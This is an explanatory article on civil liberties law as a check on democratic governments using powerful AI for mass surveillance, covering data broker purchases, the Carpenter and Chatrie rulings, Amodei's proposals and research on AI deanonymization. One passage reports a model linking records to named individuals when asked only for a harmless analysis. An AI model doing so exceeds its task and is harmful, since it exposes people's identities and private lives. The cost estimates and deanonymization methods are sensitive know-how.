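# Civil liberties legislation as a safeguard against abuse of powerful AI by democratic governments

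## What is civil liberties legislation for powerful AI, and who proposes it?

Civil liberties legislation limits what the state may do to individuals and gives people ways to enforce those limits. Familiar examples regulate wiretaps, house searches and the use of soldiers as police. Newer proposals would restrict how elected governments use powerful AI to monitor their own people, use force against them and take official action against them. Powerful AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work and can run in many copies at once. The issue is most pressing in the United States, where federal agencies buy personal data in bulk and the Pentagon announced deals in May 2026 with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks, as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* recounts.

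Suppose a government wants to know how the residents of one city live. An agency buys a year of location records from a data broker, a company that collects personal data from many sources and sells it. Each record contains a phone's advertising identifier, a time and a pair of coordinates, but no name. For each phone, an AI model works out where it is at night and on weekday mornings, matches that pattern to a name, and writes a paragraph about the owner. One owner goes to Friday prayers, visited an oncologist twice in March, and stood outside city hall during both of the spring's protests. The model does this for a million phones without anyone in the city hearing about it.

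The data purchases in this scenario already happen. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes a product that provides constantly updated records from up to 500 million mobile devices, going back as much as three years. Its American customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the military, and police departments in Los Angeles, Dallas and Baltimore. Much data of this kind comes from advertising. When an app shows an advertisement, an auction lasting less than a second decides which one, and the user's details go out to dozens or hundreds of bidding firms. Surveillance vendors join the auctions themselves or buy from brokers. The records lack names, but this protects people very little because many businesses link the identifiers to names, addresses and phone numbers. The industry itself concedes that much of the location information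 is wrong, so some of the million paragraphs would describe somebody else's life, and some residents would not appear at all.

Every step may be legal. The Supreme Court does require a warrant, a judge's permission for a specific search, before police force a company to hand over a customer's location history. It applied this rule to seven days of phone-tower records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and extended it to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. But both cases concerned data that the government had compelled a company to produce, and according to Just Security, agencies believe the rule does not cover data they buy. Once an agency holds the records, few laws limit how it may use AI to analyse them, as Axios reported in *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). When the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed to a Senate committee in March 2026 that the bureau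 buys Americans' location data, Senator Ron Wyden called the practice a Fourth Amendment violation and Senator Tom Cotton defended it, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### Four kinds of limit

A constitution, a statute, the executive's own policy, or a contract with the company that supplies the AI could stop the agency from getting its million paragraphs. These rules differ mostly in who can remove them.

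Constitutional protections are the hardest to remove. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits surveillance by prohibiting unreasonable searches and seizures. Before police search a home or another private space, they must generally persuade a "neutral and detached magistrate" to issue a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* (2026). They must swear to facts that amount to probable cause, which means good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe the particular place to be searched and the particular things to be seized. An officer who suspects a man of robbing a pharmacy can meet these requirements for his phone records from the night of the robbery. The officer could not meet them for a year of phone records from a city of a million people, because the police have no grounds to suspect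 all the residents and the request doesn't describe a particular place. The amendment's drafters wanted to prohibit general warrants, which let officers search more or less whomever they liked.

Due process protects people later, when the government acts against them. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. In civil cases that usually means notice, a hearing "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", and an impartial decision-maker, according to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*. If an agency stops a woman's disability payments because a model found her movements inconsistent with her claim, she can demand the reason and contest it before someone impartial. The right does much less for a traveller whom border officers keep pulling aside because of a watchlist entry he has never seen.

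Constitutional rules bind every branch of government, and neither a president nor a Congress can repeal them alone. But their reach depends on how judges interpret them, and judges must wait for a case. Congress can act before a case arises by passing a statute that forbids a specific practice, sets penalties and lets the people affected sue. A later Congress can repeal the statute, but a president cannot do so alone. Alan Rozenshtein (2026) based his case for legislation on this durability in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, arguing that only a statute, among the available kinds of rules for military AI, survives both a change of supplier and a change of president.

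Presidents and departments set executive policy for themselves through orders, memoranda and directives. They can write it quickly and in technical detail, but a successor can revoke it just as quickly. President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security in 2024, with a framework of safeguards, and President Trump rescinded both on 5 June 2026. The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), described the Biden memorandum as outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The replacement directive requires national security uses of AI to respect civil liberties and privacy law, but Just Security found no detail in it on how agencies should comply.

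The remaining option is for an AI company to refuse to sell its model for certain uses and write that refusal into the contract. Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explained why this is a weak way to govern surveillance. The terms bind only the parties who signed them. If the government breaks them, the company's remedy is usually money, paid months or years later. Some contracts also define their limits by existing law and Pentagon policy, and Rozenshtein observed on a Lawfare podcast in March 2026 that the Pentagon can change its own guidelines. A company that insists on stricter terms may lose the business to one that does not.

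### Why elected governments need limits

Elections protect only partly against abuse, because they come every few years and voters can punish only what they know about. A secret programme can run through several elections. Surveillance also lets the people in office learn who among their opponents is organising, giving money or has something to hide. An incumbent who uses that knowledge to frighten off a candidate or discredit a newspaper makes the next election easier to win, so voters become less able to remove a bad government when they need to. Majorities may not object either, since the first targets tend to be unpopular.

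The standard American example of a democratic government abusing its power is COINTELPRO, a long-running FBI programme of covert action "designed to disrupt and discredit" groups and individuals the bureau considered a threat to the social order. Its targets included Martin Luther King Jr., the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the movement against the Vietnam War, and local, state and federal elected officials, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. The Senate set up this committee, known as the Church Committee after its chairman, Idaho Democrat Frank Church, in January 1975, following the Watergate inquiry and press reports of CIA spying at home. It interviewed some 800 people, reviewed 110,000 documents and reported in April 1976.

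The Church Committee found "intelligence excesses" from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency to the early 1970s and blamed no single party or president. It concluded that agencies had undermined citizens' rights mainly because nobody had applied the Constitution's checks and balances to them. The committee's Republican vice-chairman, John Tower, accepted that excesses had occurred but warned Congress not to restrain the president unnecessarily on national security.

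Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a special court to issue warrants for wiretapping and surveillance. The executive branch set its own guidelines in Executive Order 12036, which a later administration revoked in 1981. FISA remains in force, which is decent evidence that statutes outlast policies. The episode also shows how late a correction can come, since the public learned of some of these operations decades after they began.

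### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, argued for such legislation in two essays in 2026. In the January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he named four ways AI could help a government intent on repression: fully autonomous weapons (which select and attack targets without further human action), surveillance, propaganda, and strategic advice to rulers. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, which he ranked ahead of other undemocratic states and AI companies.

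He ranks democracies so high because repression has always needed many people to carry it out, some of whom refuse, while AI tools need very few. According to Just Security, the US Army's domestic spying during the Vietnam War used about 1,500 agents and produced files on at least 100,000 Americans, or roughly 67 files per agent. The imagined city would have ten times as many files but hardly any agents.

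Amodei wants democracies to use AI for every defensive purpose "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He excludes mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people, calling both "entirely illegitimate". Autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice can help defend a democracy, so he asks for scrutiny and guardrails on their use, perhaps with oversight from outside the executive branch.

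Amodei argues that the Fourth Amendment may not prevent mass surveillance at home, though some readers would say it already does. He writes that the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Until now the recordings would have been nearly useless because sorting through so much talk was too difficult, but an AI system could transcribe and interpret all of it and chart the loyalties of most citizens. He therefore supports civil liberties legislation, "or maybe even a constitutional amendment", though the January essay doesn't specify what either would contain.

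The June essay is more specific. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei offered four ideas:

- Autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, should answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal panel or the judiciary might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate authority.
- The law should ban fully autonomous weapons at home, for the police as well as the military.
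- Congress should close the data broker loophole, the government's ability to buy data that it would need a court order to demand.
- Anyone facing adverse government action, such as a regulatory or legal case, should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in that case.

Mass propaganda was one of the two practices that Amodei's January essay ruled out entirely, but none of the proposals in his June essay deals with it. The proposals also would not stop the street-corner recordings. The loophole he describes concerns data that people share with companies and that the government then buys, whereas a government with its own microphones could collect the recordings itself. The ideas are also at an early stage. Alongside the June essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing AI models and a policy framework on job losses, and it promised substantial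 money for both, but the civil liberties section is only a list of things to consider.

Amodei also has a stake in the outcome. Anthropic has sold AI to the Pentagon under an agreement worth up to $200 million, and it is in litigation with the government, which blacklisted the company after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Legislation along these lines would apply part of what Anthropic sought by contract to every AI supplier, so Anthropic would no longer lose business by insisting on it. A right to AI advice would also create customers for firms like his. He does name AI companies as a danger too, and admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for someone in his position. These interests don't make his arguments wrong, and the data broker proposal hardly depends on him. In 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict government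 purchases from data brokers, but the Senate never took it up.

### The other parties

Civil liberties groups advocate reforms that predate today's AI models, mainly requiring warrants for searches of Americans' communications and ending government purchases of sensitive data. The organiser LaTosha Brown (2026), in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat*, urged Congress to pass one such measure, the bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act. AI policy specialists have also made proposals. Cullen O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposed that the executive should need congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

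Some current and former officials think the existing rules are enough. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", AP reported. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, told Axios that the department already had sufficient policy on AI and autonomous weapons. The disagreement is partly about what counts as surveillance. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count buying and analysing commercial records. If so, Parnell's assurance does not cover that practice.

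Some people doubt that any law can restrain a government with powerful AI. Rozenshtein wants Congress to legislate, but he wrote that he did not trust the Trump administration to stay within even the loose limits of existing law. Amodei's account of autonomous weapons raises the same doubt, because a fully automated drone army could obey an unlawful order that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to.

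## What can a government do with powerful AI that it could not do before?

Governments kept files on their citizens long before they had computers, but they never had the staff to read everything they could collect. AI removes that limit by making it cheap enough to read the records of a whole population. It can also combine records that reveal little individually to show a person's beliefs, health and friendships. The work can run day and night, and an official can search the results by typing a question in English.

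### The cost of reading a million files

Suppose the agency in the imagined city also holds 100 pages of records, at 500 words a page, on each of the million residents, such as purchases, online posts and licence applications. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute needs 200 minutes to read one file and perhaps another 40 to summarise it. At four hours per resident, covering the whole city takes four million hours, or a year's work for 2,000 analysts at 2,000 hours each. If an hour of an analyst's time costs $50, including benefits and office space, the agency spends $200 million.

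AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A 500-word page is roughly 670 tokens. At 700 tokens per page, which leaves room for instructions, a resident's file comes to 70,000 tokens. Another 2,000 should cover the model's output, a one-page summary and some intermediate reasoning. OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced model. Each file costs 14 cents to read and 2 cents to summarise, so the whole city costs $160,000. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol has the same prices on OpenAI's rate card for large organisations.

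The table also includes OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, Luna, which costs $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, and Anthropic's most capable public model, which costs $8 and $40 according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Reader | Cost per resident | Cost for a million residents |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst at $50 an hour | $200 | $200 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64 cents | $640,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 16 cents | $160,000 |
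| GPT-6 Luna | 0.8 cents | $8,000 |

The gap remains even if the assumptions change a lot. Analysts at $15 an hour would cost $60 million. An agency that needs servers approved under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, pays OpenAI 10% more. Even at OpenAI's rates for long documents, GPT-6 Sol would cost about $310,000. The comparison assumes that a model's summary is roughly as useful as an analyst's, which may not be true for the cheapest models.

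These figures exclude the cost of buying the data, building the software and checking the results. If an analyst spent ten minutes checking each summary, the agency would pay another $8.3 million, about fifty times the GPT-6 Sol bill, so a manager who wants to save money will look to cut checking first. Matthew Guariglia (2026), a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a congressional subcommittee in June that time constraints, protocols or disinterest prevent officials from verifying AI systems' conclusions.

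### Combining harmless records

Guariglia gave the subcommittee an example of how ordinary records become sensitive when combined. Someone often visits a mosque's website and responds to its social media posts, and their phone is near the building during services. Each record could have many explanations, but a language model given all the records can infer that the person belongs to the congregation. That inference can also be wrong, since the phone might belong to a man who sells lunch outside.

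Researchers have known for decades that a few details can single a person out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts early work which found that a postal code, birth date and gender are enough to identify 87% of Americans. But the older methods needed structured data or a skilled investigator with enough time, and most of what people reveal about themselves is in ordinary prose. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from such text with high accuracy. By 2025, a system by Yuntao Du and colleagues was extracting personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy.

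Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI could identify people by name as well as guess their traits. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and handles from their profiles. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might have needed hours.

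The test probably overstates the danger to careful people, since these users had once published the link themselves. The researchers therefore also measured how many people their system could find if 99% of its guesses had to be right. When they matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, it found 45% of the matches, whereas an older statistical method found 0.1%. At the same standard, it found only 2.8% of matches across film forums on Reddit. People who had written more were much easier to find. With the standard relaxed to 90%, the system found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

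Newer models can sometimes identify an anonymous writer from a single text, without searching the web or comparing it with a second account. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier models need only one text*. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. On recent Reddit comments, it found the right username 31% of the time, rising to 69% for people with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year and falling to 2% for people with none. The method therefore threatens the anonymity of activists and columnists who write constantly far more than that of people who rarely post.

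A list of suspects makes it easier for a model to identify an anonymous writer. When Desai and colleagues gave the model the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%. An agency looking for the author of a leaked memo could use its staff directory in the same way, although the method would work mainly on staff who have published a lot online. Writers have only weak defences against this. Rewriting the text with another AI model reduced Claude Opus 5.5's success on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%, and deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models that have already trained on them.

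In 0.3% of its answers, Fable 5.2 gave the wrong name while reporting at least 80% confidence. If that rate held over a million texts, an agency would get 3,000 wrong names at that level of confidence, with no easy way to tell them from the correct ones.

Film ratings and search histories can also reveal who someone is. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents two slightly altered film ratings from one Netflix user and asked them to find that user among 1,000 anonymous records. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 56–60% for an older method that experts had built by hand. In a harder test, an agent read 40 anonymous AOL search histories, chosen for their repeated references to the same places, jobs or interests, and identified 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence.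 Identifying someone this way links their name to all the searches in their history, including any about illness or debt. In a separate benchmark, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right individual in 16 of 20 cases when the researchers had asked only for a harmless analysis.

AI models can estimate where a photograph was taken. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models reached 61% accuracy on pictures like those people post on social media but did poorly on generic street scenes. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes another test, in which OpenAI's o3 located 50 private selfies much more accurately than non-experts did. Both tests used models that are now more than a year old.

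### Monitoring that never stops

A model can update a file daily, whereas a file that analysts take a year to compile is out of date when they finish it. Suppose each resident of the city generates one new page of records a day, and GPT-6 Sol reads it and adds a 75-word note to the resident's file. At the same prices, that costs $2,400 a day for the whole city, or a little under $900,000 a year. With human readers, the agency would need more than 4,000 people on shift every day just to read the pages.

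AI also lets officials search records by meaning. In a conventional database, an official can search only for what someone recorded in a field, such as a name or a number plate. AI systems can convert each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts about similar things have similar numbers. An official might type "city employees who have complained about the mayor and went to both protests". The software converts the question in the same way and retrieves the files with the closest numbers. A model then reads those files and writes an answer. Lermen and colleagues used this kind of search to narrow their 89,000 accounts to 100 candidates before a model compared them in detail.

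Governments can therefore reverse the order of an investigation. Before smartphones, Guariglia noted, following one person took a great deal of work, and nobody could collect records of that person's past movements. Officials had to choose a suspect before they started watching. Once everyone's records have been summarised, officials can decide a year later what to search for and find the people who match.

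### What US agencies are doing

American immigration enforcement provides the best-documented recent examples. Procurement records confirm that ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, has bought AI for monitoring social media. A five-year, $5.7 million contract made public in September 2025 gives it licences for Zignal Labs, a platform also used by the Pentagon and the Israeli military, according to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025). ICE also published a request for information from contractors who could search social media around the clock, according to Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025).

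In December 2026 the Christian Science Monitor and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported on documents describing a wider ICE plan to monitor social media. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that ICE wanted contractors to watch nine platforms, including Facebook, Reddit and LinkedIn, and to deliver daily summaries of "negative references to ICE". According to MATR's *UC Berkeley uncovers ICE’s plans to surveil social media in real time* (2026), a 36-page Homeland Security document authorises contractors to build psychological profiles of users, work out their exact locations and recover their deleted messages. ICE then hired the company Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026).

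These documents are good evidence of what ICE asked for and what it allows, but weaker evidence of what contractors have done, such as how many profiles they have built or of whom. It is also unclear how much of the Amivero work AI will do, since Wilkins's account describes contractors and daily reports but no AI. ICE says its purpose is to find threats and "dangerous activities" that could disrupt its lawful work. Wilkins calls this a pretext for watching critics, and the request for daily reports of negative comments supports that reading, because most criticism of an agency threatens nobody.

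Evidence about the Pentagon is thinner. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) cites a New York Times story that the department wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. This reported negotiating position does not establish that the department runs such a programme. Some police departments already combine data in this way. Guariglia pointed to real-time crime centres, where AI-enhanced platforms merge information, sometimes from hundreds of sources.

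### What people stop saying and reading

Surveillance can lead people to give up lawful speech or reading because they think somebody is watching. This chilling effect can occur even if no official ever acts on what the surveillance finds. For example, ICE's monitoring document offers social media users one way to opt out, which is not to post (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*), so anyone who opts out gives up lawful speech to avoid a government file.

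The best-known measurement comes from *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, a 2016 paper by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting communications data on a huge scale. Penney compared monthly traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after the revelations. Views fell by 20–30%, depending on the measure, and traffic that had been rising began to decline. He did not find the same pattern in groups of less sensitive articles.

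Page counts do not show who stopped reading or why. They combine American readers with everyone else who uses the English Wikipedia, and a war or a bombing can affect traffic to such articles more than fear of surveillance does. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked for the same effect in Google searches and found a much smaller one, a fall of a few per cent in searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

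Elizabeth Stoycheff avoided some of these problems with an experiment, also published in 2016. She reminded a randomly chosen subset of 255 participants that the government monitors online activity, then showed everyone a post about American air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to express a view they believed to be unpopular. But her survey, taken minutes after the reminder, measured only what participants said they would do.

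Together these studies make it likely that some people hold back when they know about surveillance, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The studies also predate AI that can read every post. People might hold back more now that even their most obscure comments can be read. They might also have become used to surveillance, since a decade of targeted advertising has taught most of them that companies track what they do.

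### Does AI only speed up old practices?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that any of it is new. Agents have long opened letters and followed suspects, and an agency willing to spend $200 million could have its million summaries without AI. Lermen and colleagues partly agree. They write that a skilled investigator would recognise the clues their system uses, so AI mainly changes the cost.

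On some tasks, AI can do more than human experts. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) compared models with experts who tried to guess which of several colleagues had written an anonymous scientific text. The models picked up signs of authorship that the experts could not reliably detect. Similarly, no human investigator knows the writing of thousands of Reddit users well enough to identify one from a single comment.

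The objection fails even where cost is the only difference, because high cost was itself a protection. *A National Strategy on Privacy and Civil Liberties* (Marthews and Tucker, 2020) argues that constitutional guarantees were easier to maintain in the twentieth century because surveillance was expensive. Guariglia told Congress much the same. If a file costs $200, an official needs a reason to open it, and a supervisor with a limited budget will ask for that reason. Files on a whole city would cost $200 million, which the agency would have to request from Congress, and Congress could refuse. The GPT-6 Sol bill of $160,000 is less than 3% of the value of ICE's Zignal contract, and an agency could pay it from an existing budget without any legislator noticing.

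Some costs remain, because the agency still has to obtain the records and still needs officers to question or arrest people, at least until AI can also do more of the officers' work. High costs also never protected everyone, since the FBI was willing to pay to follow Martin Luther King Jr. They protected people whom officials had no particular reason to investigate, and a $160,000 search of a whole city would include all of those people.

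## What does existing US law already forbid?

In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that its contract needed no ban on mass surveillance of Americans because the law already forbids it. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, offered to acknowledge the relevant laws in writing but refused to add a separate ban, according to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. Anthropic replied that where such surveillance is legal, it is legal only because "the law has not yet caught up" with AI.

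No federal statute bans mass surveillance by name, but several ban particular ways of collecting information. The Wiretap Act of 1968 generally makes it a crime to intercept phone calls without a court order, and FISA covers most national security wiretaps inside the country. After Snowden's revelations, Congress stopped the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. None of these laws clearly covers using AI to collect public information about people in bulk. Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic had objected to the Pentagon using its AI this way, according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. Whether such collection is legal depends mainly on the Fourth Amendment.

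### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures, so a court must first decide whether the police conducted a search. If they did not, they needed neither a warrant nor a reason. Until the 1960s, the answer usually depended on whether officers had trespassed on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had listened to a gambler's calls through a microphone fixed to the outside of a phone booth. They never entered the booth, but the Supreme Court still found that they had conducted a search. Under the test that grew out of *Katz*, officials conduct a search when they intrude on something a person tries to keep private, if society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

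People generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they do in public view. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that police didn't need a warrant to use a radio beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, because anyone on the road could have seen the car.

The third-party doctrine removes protection from much of what people do in private. In the 1970s the Court held that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records of their cheques and deposits, or in the phone numbers they dialled. It reasoned that anyone who gives information to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it on. At the time this exposed a few kinds of record, but companies now hold most people's messages, photographs, searches and location records.

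*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) set the first major limit on the third-party doctrine for digital records. Police investigating robberies had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records. Phone towers had logged his position about 101 times a day, each time placing him within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining the records was a search. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that such records reveal far more than bank slips, and that people don't really choose to share them because modern life requires a phone.

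Roberts called the decision narrow. He did not question ordinary tools such as security cameras, and he said the opinion did not cover techniques for collecting information on foreign affairs or national security. The Pentagon does most of its surveillance for those purposes, so *Carpenter* is weaker support for the claim that military surveillance is already illegal than for the same claim about police surveillance.

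### Chatrie v. United States

*Chatrie* arose from a robbery on 20 May 2019, when a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had no suspect, but cameras and witnesses placed the robber by a neighbouring church beforehand, apparently talking on a phone. The following month officers obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. They sent it to Google. More than 500 million people had turned on Google's Location History feature, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes and could place it within 20 metres.

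The warrant set out three steps:

1. Google supplied anonymous records for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
2. Officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, including movements outside the circle.
3. Officers chose three of the nine, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight afterwards.

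Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. The judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. On appeal, a panel of the Fourth Circuit held that no search had taken place, and the full court then split seven to seven on that question.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, found Google's location records even more revealing than those in *Carpenter*. They located Chatrie much more precisely, typically about 720 times a day, and could show which floor of a building a phone was on. Many users also treated the records as a private journal, looking up a restaurant they had liked or how far they had walked.

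The government mainly argued that obtaining two hours of someone's movements reveals too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer is private, and that police could use a short window to see who attended a gun show or a political rally. She also said a time limit would be hard to apply, asking whether officers allowed six hours of records without a warrant could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30. Most importantly for mass surveillance, she argued that a short request does little to limit the intrusion, because officials who can pick any two hours from a record of everyone's movements have great power over all those people.

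The government also invoked the third-party doctrine, arguing that users had chosen to turn Location History on and that about two-thirds of account holders did not use it. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and did not say in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location. She added that nearly everything on a smartphone requires users to opt in, including email and photo storage. She concluded that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

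Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that this was a search but would abandon both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He treated the location history as Chatrie's property even though Google stored it, much as a driver who hands his keys to a valet still owns the car.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, raised a practical objection that the majority did not fully answer. Bank records can reveal someone's religion, politics and medical treatment, yet they remain unprotected. He asked whether police now need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and said the majority had given lower courts no way to tell. He thought Chatrie had voluntarily given Google a short record centred on a public place, and that legislatures should take the lead in regulating new technology. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined most of this reasoning, though she accepted *Carpenter*.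 Alito and Justice Clarence Thomas also thought the Court should not have taken the case, partly because Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. The ruling still matters because many other apps collect location data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep that data.

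The Court left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each step of the warrant was specific enough and rested on probable cause. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps failed, because officers rather than a magistrate chose whom to pursue. The officers first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

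It also remains open whether a court can ever approve a geofence warrant. To find 19 phones, Google had to search the records of all its Location History users, and the Fifth Circuit has called geofence warrants modern general warrants, which no court can approve. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that this reasoning would also threaten other searches that start with a database and look for a suspect. One example is the keyword warrant, which orders a search engine company to identify everyone who typed a particular phrase, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* explains. Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing, because the good-faith rule is likely to keep the evidence against him admissible.

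### The mosaic theory

Under the mosaic theory, many observations together can amount to a search even if none would alone, because harmless records can become revealing when combined. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., used this reasoning to reject 28 days of warrantless GPS tracking of a suspect's car. The Supreme Court affirmed that decision in *United States v. Jones* (2012) because police had trespassed by attaching the device, but five justices also accepted that long-term tracking invades privacy.

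Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, criticised the theory that year because courts would have to decide how long surveillance can last before it counts as a search, which techniques to add together, and whether observations by different agencies count as one mosaic. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, an analysis by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that *Chatrie* may end the theory in practice. That seems right for phone locations that police obtain from companies, because a court can now find that a search occurred from two hours of records and no longer needs a month of them.

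The theory still matters for information whose individual records are not protected, such as number plates seen on a public road. In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts held that using four plate-reading cameras on two bridges was not a search, because they revealed too little of a driver's movements, but said that using a large enough network could be one.

The closest precedent for the imagined city comes from Baltimore, where police hired a company to photograph most of the city from aircraft for up to 12 hours a day. The city argued that the images identified nobody because each person appeared only as a dot. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit held, 8–7, that police conduct a search when they access such images, because they could work out who the dots were from their movements and other records. The agency's AI identifies phones in the same way. But Baltimore commissioned its surveillance,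 and the ruling does not settle whether an agency conducts a search when it buys existing records.

### Is analysis a search?

Suppose an agency uses an AI model to read records it obtained lawfully. Courts generally require the government to justify acquiring information, but let police study what they already hold as often as they like. *Riley v. California* (2014) is an important exception, requiring officers to get a warrant before searching the contents of a phone they lawfully seized during an arrest. The comparison with AI is imperfect because officers holding a locked phone have not yet obtained the information inside it, whereas the agency already has the text of its records.

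*Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government in *Chatrie*. Kerr has argued for two decades that a computer search occurs when a person sees information, rather than when a machine processes it. If software scans a million files and shows an official 40 names, a court following this approach would look at what the query and results reveal to the official, rather than at the size of the database. The approach usefully ignores harmless scans, such as a virus check on a government server. It fits powerful AI less well, because an AI agent could read a traveller's file and send him for extra questioning without any official seeing the file. A court would then have to treat the agent's decision as the point at which the information was exposed, or find that no search had occurred.

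The law professor Emily Berman argued in *When Database Queries Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2017) that a query can itself be a search, even if the government collected the data lawfully. A federal appeals court in New York gave this view some support in 2019, when it held that searching stored foreign-intelligence communications for information about an American may need its own Fourth Amendment justification. The case for Berman's view is stronger now that AI can infer facts that appear in no single record. For example, an agency could infer from a woman's shopping and travel records that she is ill, even if she never told the shop or the airline.

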